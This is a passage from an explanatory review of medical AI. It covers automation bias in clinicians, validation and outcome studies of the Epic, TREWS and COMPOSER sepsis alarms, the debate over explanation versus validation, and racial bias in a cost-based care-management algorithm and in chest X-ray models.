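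Results also varied between individuals in obstetric ultrasound. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from scans. The AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The system could also explain a prediction by comparing the scan with typical examples, but some sonographers did worse with these explanations than without them.

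### Brain scans and the advice doctors rejected

The news report *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) describes a trial in The Lancet Digital Health which found that rejecting good advice did more harm than following bad advice. This is almost certainly the same study summarised in the abstract *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), because the dates, tasks and number of participants match.

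Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised readers looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each reader saw every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Readers often overruled correct advice when they were uncertain. Gaube and colleagues found that readers did this less often when the advice was annotated, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

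Yesil reports that correct, annotated advice raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI, with an interval from 1.49 to 2.28. At that ratio, a reader who was right 80% of the time unaided, or odds of 4 to 1, would be right about 88% of the time with the advice. But the comparison combines the effect of the prediction with that of the annotation, and because it covers only cases in which the AI was right, it cannot show what the annotations did when the AI was wrong. Correct annotated advice did not significantly shorten reading times, perhaps because readers spent time checking the marks.

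Whether rejecting correct advice or accepting incorrect advice does more harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a reader rejects 20% of correct advice and accepts 60% of incorrect advice.

| Accuracy of the AI on 50 scans | Errors from rejecting good advice | Errors from accepting bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 40, wrong on 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Right on 25, wrong on 25 | 5 | 15 |

The reader behaves the same way in both rows, yet under-reliance looks like the bigger problem in the first and over-reliance in the second. Half of the AI-assisted vignettes in the JAMA trial used a model with a planted fault, so the trial's results and those of the brain-scan study can both be right.

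An explanation that only makes people follow advice more often will improve their results with a good model and worsen them with a bad one, as in the blood-ordering example. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024) studied people deciding how urgently patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, should see a specialist. Participants departed from the AI's recommendation significantly more when it came without an explanation. Those using an inherently interpretable model overestimated urgency less often than people without AI, but people working with AI still performed worse than the AI alone.

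### Measuring automation bias

A strict measure of automation bias counts negative consultations, in which a clinician who was right without help switches to a wrong answer after seeing incorrect advice. Counting every wrong answer that follows wrong advice would include mistakes the clinician might have made alone.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this measure with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but the rate of negative consultations was about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates between 6% and 11%. Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

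Numerical estimates also allow a finer measure, the weight of advice:

W = (F − I) / (A − I)

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people generally moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way. In their own statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's first one.

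Moving halfway toward advice is reasonable when the adviser is independent and about as good as the person advised, but it becomes a problem when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice. Experience offers some protection, since more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those more confident in their unaided estimates.

People with less expertise often have more to gain from an explanation, as the junior clinicians in the insulin study did. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier study by Gaube's group, in which doctors outside radiology, for instance in internal or emergency medicine, stood to benefit most from explained advice on X-rays. People with less expertise are also less able to recognise bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 10% of 50 family doctors correctly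 disagreed with an AI that was wrong about a skin problem.

### Hiding doubtful advice

If clinicians cannot reliably reject bad advice, a system could withhold it, an approach called selective prediction. Developers usually evaluate this approach by simulation, assuming that clinicians given no prediction will decide just as they would without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians, again using patients with respiratory failure.

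The clinicians treated three patients without AI and six with it. For one group, the system displayed all its predictions, including wrong ones. For the other, it replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones with a message that it was deferring to the clinician, but still displayed its other predictions for the same patient. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the filter was much better than any hospital could have. The figures below cover only the decisions for which the system had doubtful predictions.

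| | Without AI | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed treatments that patients needed. When the AI showed no prediction for a disease, they may have assumed that the patient did not have it, although they had to tick a box confirming that a missing prediction did not mean this. The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the diseases whose predictions were hidden. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be more harmful than giving an unnecessary one.

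The increase in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used an AI tool in practice and 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the clinicians who had used AI were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession.

### Deciding before seeing the AI

Another design asks clinicians to record their own diagnosis before the AI's answer appears. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study in which clinicians performed best when they saw a prediction without an explanation. People relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. The findings suggest that committing to a first diagnosis may reduce over-reliance.

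This order keeps a record of what the clinician first thought, which a hospital could use to count negative consultations. It won't remove the AI's influence, since people in weight-of-advice experiments also make their own estimate first and still move towards the advice. It also adds a step to every case, including the many in which the AI is right.

Neither design repairs a biased model. AuntMinnie reports that the JAMA researchers doubted whether clinicians could reliably catch flawed AI, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that developers should look for bias before a model reaches patients. A developer can compare a model's errors across thousands of patients over 80, but a clinician in the trial saw three patients with biased predictions.

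### What vignettes leave out

A vignette gives every participant identical information, which makes comparisons fair. But participants can't test a doubtful diagnosis as they normally would, by examining the patient again, asking a colleague or seeing whether the first dose of a drug works. Clinicians treating real patients might therefore catch some of the errors that participants in the JAMA trial missed.

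Other differences suggest the opposite. Clinicians answering a survey at home have no patients waiting, and an editorial published with the trial warned that time pressure would probably make errors from automation bias worse. Participants in these experiments also see bad advice far more often than they would with a good commercial product. After months of correct predictions, a doctor may stop looking closely at the explanations, and an experiment with six AI-assisted cases cannot detect that change.

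Many of the studies are also small. Ud Din and colleagues, in their review of medical imaging, considered any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias. The insulin experiment had eight participants, and *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), in which physicians inspected heat maps of brain MRI scans, appears to have had six.

Experiments of this kind do not measure what happens to patients. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai deployed the insulin system in December 2022, but He and colleagues tested its explanations on past records. They could compare doses with the specialists' choices there, but not with the patients' later blood sugar.

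## Sepsis alarms and the safety of deployed systems

Hospitals have used automatic sepsis alarms for years, so researchers can study what happens after an AI system goes into service. Sepsis is easier to treat in its early hours, but its signs overlap with those of many other illnesses. An alarm system recalculates each patient's risk from the electronic health record, typically every 15 minutes or every hour, and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. Three American systems, the Epic Sepsis Model, TREWS and COMPOSER, differ in how well they predict sepsis, the reasons shown for an alert and how much is known about their effect on patients.

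### An alarm that followed the doctors

Epic Systems, a maker of health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model. They used data from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of the university's patients, with sepsis occurring in 2,552 stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. Its alarm went off in 18% of stays (6,971) but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the specificity as 83% and the positive predictive value as 12%.

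Even the 843 correct alarms added little, because all but 183 of those patients received antibiotics in time anyway. About one alarm in 38 therefore identified a patient with sepsis whom doctors were treating too late.

Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes. Billing codes are a poor proxy label because they can show that a hospital treated sepsis without showing when the illness began.

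Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor was one reason for its poor results. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so a model with that input can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect one.

A later Michigan study tested this by removing data that existed because clinicians already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy was 87% at first, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably AUCs, since the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares accuracy on the earliest data to a coin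 toss.

Results at other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in individual validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital comparison in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish in patients who are already very ill, so the alarm may be less reliable in the hospitals with the greatest need for it.

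### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUC was higher than the old model's at every site.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
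| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital cannot simply copy another's settings. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer.

The new model also does better before doctors act. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in diagnosing sepsis). However, the model is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and a hospital would have no dependable warning for those patients.

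By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Alarm arithmetic for one ward

Suppose a ward admits 2,000 patients a year, 5% of them (100) develop sepsis, and a nurse spends ten minutes checking each alarm. The table applies the published sensitivity and specificity to this ward.

| Model and where it was tested | Cases caught | False alarms | Correct alarms | Checking time |
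|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | 33 | 323 | 9% | 59 hours |
| Version 2, Michigan | 60 | 323 | 16% | 64 hours |
| Version 2, Emory | 60 | 114 | 34% | 29 hours |

In the first row, the alarm would correctly flag 33 of the 100 patients with sepsis (33%) and wrongly flag 323 of the 1,900 other patients (17%). Nurses would spend almost two hours checking alarms for each case found, and 67 patients with sepsis would get no alarm.

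As with the blood clots, a larger share of alarms is false where the illness is rarer. On a ward where 2% of patients develop sepsis, 17% of the alarms would be correct if the system were as accurate as it was at Emory.

These figures count each patient once, but the model scores patients every 15 minutes and can raise many alerts for the same person. Counting every score above the threshold, Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

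Staff may stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. Mirugwe cites a health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

### TREWS and the patients whose alerts went unanswered

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, with nurses and intensive-care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians who used it, explains that the developers responded to clinicians' feedback by making the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Each alert therefore includes a medical finding that staff can verify, though waiting for that finding may delay the warning. Clinicians record their own evaluation on the system's page.

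*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 visits, or about 7%, across five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The system's sensitivity was 82%. These results look much better than those of Epic's first model, but the studies defined sepsis differently, and clinicians who had just read an alert may have been more inclined to confirm sepsis.

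The main outcome study, by Adams and colleagues, covered more than 590,000 visits. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the study's central result was that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response, although Mirugwe calls it a trial.

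This difference could arise even if a fast response saved no one. Suppose sepsis is obvious in 1,000 patients, of whom 12% die, and hard to recognise in another 1,000, of whom 20% die. Clinicians quickly confirm the alert for most of the obvious cases but for fewer of the difficult ones.

| | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 800 (96 deaths) | 200 (24 deaths) |
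| Difficult cases | 400 (80 deaths) | 600 (120 deaths) |
| Death rate | 14.7% | 18.0% |

The gap is 3.3 points, although speed made no difference to any patient. Researchers can adjust for illness severity and other recorded differences, but not for unrecorded ones, such as how busy the ward was or how clearly a patient could describe the symptoms. The comparison also does not show how many patients would have died without TREWS, because every patient in it had an alert.

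### COMPOSER and the patients it does not score

Alerts from COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego, include more explicit reasons. When a nurse opens a high-risk patient's chart, an alert lists the inputs that contributed most to the score, often including temperature, heart rate and white blood cell count. This is a form of feature attribution. The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is under way or that a doctor will be told immediately.

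The system also withholds a score from patients unlike those it was trained on. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it first compares a patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data are more unusual than about 95% of the examples in both groups, the result is "indeterminate". This step uses conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods for controlling how often a model errs. The comparison can also catch typing errors and missing tests.

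Across more than six million hourly checks, COMPOSER labelled as indeterminate about 20% of the checks on patients without sepsis and 8% of the checks on patients with sepsis. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis received no score at all.

COMPOSER raised 85% fewer false alarms than a plain neural network in an outside hospital's intensive care units. But the two models differed in more than COMPOSER's withholding of scores, so withholding may not explain the whole reduction. The reported positive predictive value also rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, which is hard to reconcile with such a large cut in false alarms if both models caught about the same share of cases.

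Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one at low risk. A nurse who sees no COMPOSER alert cannot tell from that alone whether the patient's score is low or missing. The selective-prediction experiment by Jabbour's group suggests that the difference matters, because clinicians missed more needed treatments when the system hid its uncertain predictions.

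### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

Two emergency departments began using COMPOSER in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the previous 23 months with 1,152 from the next five months. They report that the in-hospital death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, equivalent to 22 fewer deaths.

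The actual death rate fell by less, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The researchers' statistical model, based on earlier trends, the season, patient numbers and illness severity, predicted that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without the alarm. Adjusting for the season is sensible because sepsis patients do worse in winter, and most of the five months were winter or early spring. But more than half of the estimated benefit comes from this predicted rise. Comparing the two periods directly gives about nine fewer deaths instead of 22.

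Other changes at the same time could also explain a fall in deaths. The hospital had spent six months preparing, with training sessions for nurses, and the project may have made staff more alert to sepsis in general. Boussina and colleagues know of no other improvement programme in that period, but both departments used COMPOSER, so there was no comparison group. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

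The alarm may also have changed which patients counted as having sepsis. The definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, both of which an alert can prompt. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it, or roughly 110 more over the five months than at the old rate. If all the additional patients had mild cases and survived, they alone would have lowered the death rate from about 10.5% to 9.5%. However, patients were about equally ill on average in both periods, which counts against this explanation. The increase in sepsis patients may also be due to winter.

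After the launch, hospital staff completed the recommended set of early treatments for 53.4% of sepsis patients, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. Nurses notified a doctor in over half of the alerts, and those patients received antibiotics sooner, though theirs were presumably the clearest cases. The study did not measure harm to people without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

Randomised trials would address many of these doubts, but few sepsis alarms have been tested in one. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found one such trial among 11 studies in emergency care. At a hospital in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alarm, compared with about 60% without it. Boussina and colleagues cite a trial of another system in 142 patients, which found fewer deaths. They also cite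 a small trial of Epic's own alarm at one centre, in which patients in the alarm group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following 28 days. An alarm with mediocre accuracy can apparently help if the hospital organises a good response to it, although one small trial is weak evidence.

### Validation or explanation?

Boussina and colleagues tested the alarm, the displayed reasons, the training and the messages to doctors together, so their study cannot show whether the reasons helped. Some writers, including Alex John London, think that hardly matters. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice. He wants regulators to restrict each system to tasks on which tests have established its accuracy, and to compare it with usual care in prospective trials. On this view, the mistake with the pneumonia model would have been to use predictions about hospital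 patients to decide whom to send home.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a similar case in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They argue that a post hoc explanation gives doctors "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how a black box works. A tiny change in an image can produce a quite different explanation, and after an accident the explanation may mislead investigators about what went wrong. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing the details of their trials because they trust the approval process, and Babic and colleagues want trust in AI to be established the same way. They make an exception for rationing decisions, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where fairness may call for an interpretable model even if it is less accurate.

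In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept explanations as a tool for developers who examine a model across many patients, but object to using them to justify a single result. They call instead for validation in as many different populations as possible. Ghassemi is also one of many contributors to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that experts certify systems by checking their predictions against real outcomes.

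Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, replies that a doctor may be justified in believing a validated AI's output but still not be equipped to discuss it with a patient. Suppose a validated system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. To decide, she needs to know why this is likely to work better than a smaller operation, and she cannot learn this from the system's average accuracy. Holm concedes that current AI explanations are imperfect but points out that simplified scientific models, such as the ideal gas law, can still explain things.

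*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual criticism of heat maps is weaker for health records, because a blood glucose value has a clear meaning that a doctor can compare with other evidence. It also argues that hospitals need not choose between validation and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and explanations let developers discard implausible models before starting one.

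Hatherley and colleagues also doubt that accuracy is enough, but they share some of the other side's concerns about post hoc methods. An explanation describes how a system reached a result, but a clinician who disagrees with the result needs a justification, a reason to think it is right, which a list of influential inputs may not provide. They therefore put more hope in inherently interpretable models.

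### The dispute applied to the three alarms

Researchers had to validate Epic's first sepsis model on thousands of patients to establish that it missed two in three cases. Explanations attached to its alarms could not have revealed this, because when the model missed a case, the nurse received no alarm and therefore no explanation to question.

Yet hospitals might have found the problem with Epic's system sooner if they could have read the model. It was a logistic regression, the same type of model in which the pneumonia researchers could see the asthma error as a negative weight. Epic kept it proprietary, so the main obstacle to reading it was commercial, and disclosing the weights would have been enough without a post hoc explanation. A hospital that saw a large weight on antibiotics could then have asked, before installing the model, whether its alarms would come too late.

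Epic's second version uses boosted trees, which are much harder to read, but it predicts sepsis better. The improvement came from correcting faults in the earlier method and tuning the model to each hospital.

TREWS and COMPOSER both give staff reasons they can check, and outcome studies of both systems are encouraging, but the studies did not compare the alarms with and without those reasons. In the sepsis dosing experiment, adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation did not substantially change what doctors prescribed. Doctors can also contest a sepsis alarm without knowing its reasons, by examining the patient and ordering a lactate test. Holm's argument about shared decisions applies less strongly here than in the breast cancer example, because the alarm calls for an urgent check and leaves the choice of treatment open.

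A good average result in validation may not apply to an unusual patient. COMPOSER's indeterminate label partly addresses this problem by flagging some of these patients, without explaining any prediction.

### How much validation exists

Relying on validation requires someone to validate the systems, and for most medical AI nobody has published the relevant studies. Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

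| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

The search could have missed trials that developers never registered or that used another product name. Some devices, such as software that sharpens an image, may not need a study of deaths. But even if the number of devices tested on patient outcomes were ten times higher than the search found, it would be only about 2% of the total.

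US rules partly explain the shortage. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Mirugwe reports that 60 of the 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024 were later recalled, mostly for diagnostic errors, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

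Sepsis alarms could spread with even less scrutiny. Shashikumar and colleagues noted in 2021 that no machine-learning sepsis predictor was yet legally marketed as a medical device, although hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's. Independent validation of that model appeared three years after its release.

### Monitoring after deployment

A validated system can still deteriorate when patients or working practices change. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off the Epic alerts because nurses reported receiving too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two explanations. Distribution shift may have made the model less accurate, since COVID-19 was a new disease. Alternatively, the alarms may have been right more often than they seemed, because more than a quarter of hospitalised patients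 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. An overstretched ward still cannot respond to every correct alarm.

Before the San Diego team launched COMPOSER, doctors reviewed its output in real time while nurses saw no alerts. A dashboard now tracks the median of every input and shows when a median leaves its normal range, which could indicate a broken laboratory feed or a change in the patient population. Every two weeks the team also measures sensitivity and positive predictive value, and it has set limits on how far these may fall before it retrains the model. It had not needed to retrain the model by the time of the 2024 study.

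The alert load also needs monitoring. In tests, COMPOSER raised 0.042 false alarms per emergency patient per hour, or about 20 a day in a department with 20 occupied beds. In use, the two departments together had only about eight alerts a day, true and false, partly because the system sends no alerts for 8 to 12 hours after a nurse responds. Nurses left about 6% of alerts unacknowledged. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that also reads clinical notes when a score is borderline. It explains each symptom it extracts from the notes, which gives reviewers another step to check.

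The treatment that follows a sepsis alarm can make the alarm's accuracy harder to measure. If early treatment prevents organ failure, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the monitoring team will count a correct warning as a false alarm. A false alarm can also be counted as correct, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics that the patient does not need, and those orders help the patient qualify as a sepsis case.

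Wong and colleagues recognised that the second error could have inflated their results for Epic's new version. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch. A better test would have run both versions silently, so that alerts couldn't influence the doctors, but the hospitals already depended on the alarms for patient care.

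## Racial bias in a care-management algorithm and in chest X-ray models

A model can pass validation and still disadvantage one group of patients, especially if developers validate it against a skewed outcome. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in commercial software that chose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, similar tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

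The extra care came from programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use a risk score to find the patients who need them most. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolment.

### Cost as a proxy for illness

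The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, but not race. Its score predicted the patient's medical costs in the coming year, with cost serving as a proxy label for the need for care. Most of the industry used this proxy, which was convenient because insurers record every payment and sicker people cost more on average.

But a person's costs depend on how much care they receive as well as on how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty with transport, work or child care, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Spending on Black patients was also lower for surgery and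 specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately therefore tends to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient.

The researchers exposed the bias by comparing 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at equal scores.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
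| Costs the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the threshold for automatic enrolment | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for costs in both Black and White patients, so checking it against costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong. At the enrolment threshold, however, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney disease than White patients with the same score.

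To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A check for statistical parity, which compares the share of each group that a model selects, would have given the false impression that the software favoured Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample and nearly 18% of those selected. Black patients were much sicker on average, and a selection based on illness would have included far more of them.

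### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
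| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but this group then accounted for less of the total spending. That matters to an insurer that runs the programme to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the label with an index of predicted health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. A count of recorded illnesses is still a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

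Doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients, so they could have corrected the score, but they changed little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

### Would an explanation have exposed the bias?

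A faithful explanation of one patient's score might have listed high past costs, diabetes and two recent hospital stays, which are all sensible reasons to expect high costs. Race would not have been on the list. Unlike the asthma term in the pneumonia model, which looked wrong to anyone who knew medicine, a large positive weight on past costs would have looked right, so reviewers might have approved even an inherently interpretable model.

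The fault was in the choice of label. Explanations of a model's calculations show how it turns inputs into a prediction, but not whether it predicts the right thing. The faulty choice of label is an example of what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness, because the developers' statement of the problem left out unequal access to care.

An explanation could still have raised suspicion in an individual case. If a doctor saw that low past spending had reduced a very ill patient's score, and knew that the patient had missed appointments for lack of transport, the doctor would have had good reason to distrust the score. But finding out that the problem affected Black patients in general required comparing scores with health across thousands of people.

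A plain statement that the score predicted spending would have been more useful than a list of influential inputs, but it could only have prompted the comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias and its cause because they had the software's inputs, predictions and training label, and separate data on patients' health. Outside researchers rarely get all of these for a commercial product.

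### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Researchers have also found differences between groups in models that read images. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three public collections of chest X-rays (707,626 images in all), separately and combined. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a disease whom a network labelled as having no finding. In a triage system, an underdiagnosed patient might wait longer to see a doctor.

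In the Boston collection, the only one with data on race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common among Black and Hispanic patients, women, people under 20 and people insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still among patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. The pattern for age and sex was similar in the Stanford collection, but in the third, from a research hospital, men and people over 80 had the highest rates. The result for people over 80 was based on very few images.

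Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false diagnoses. If these patients' X-rays had simply been harder to classify, both kinds of error should have been more common. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the networks were biased towards labelling these patients healthy.

The problem persists in more recent models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of from disease labels. On 666 Stanford X-rays, it detected three conditions about as well as radiologists or better, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did. The size of the racial gap is uncertain because the test would have included only about 36 images of Black patients if their share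 matched that in the full Stanford collection, about 5%.

### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on the measure. A model has equal error rates, also called equalised odds, if its sensitivity and false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients it flags) are the same in both groups. It has equal predictive value if its alarms are equally likely to be correct in both groups.

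An imperfect model can't satisfy both when the disease is more common in one group. Let p be the share of a group with the disease, TPR the sensitivity (the true-positive rate), PPV the positive predictive value and FPR the false-positive rate. In a group of N patients, the model raises p × N × TPR correct alarms. For each correct alarm there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false alarms by the number of healthy patients, (1 − p) × N, gives

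FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, and the model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a positive predictive value of 0.6 in both groups. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 240 | 80 |
| False alarms | 160 | 53 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.60 | 0.60 |
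| Healthy patients | 700 | 900 |
| False-positive rate | 0.23 | 0.06 |

A healthy person in group A is almost four times as likely to receive a false alarm as a healthy person in group B. The hospital could equalise the false-positive rates by accepting 206 false alarms in group B, but then only 28% of the alarms in that group would be correct.

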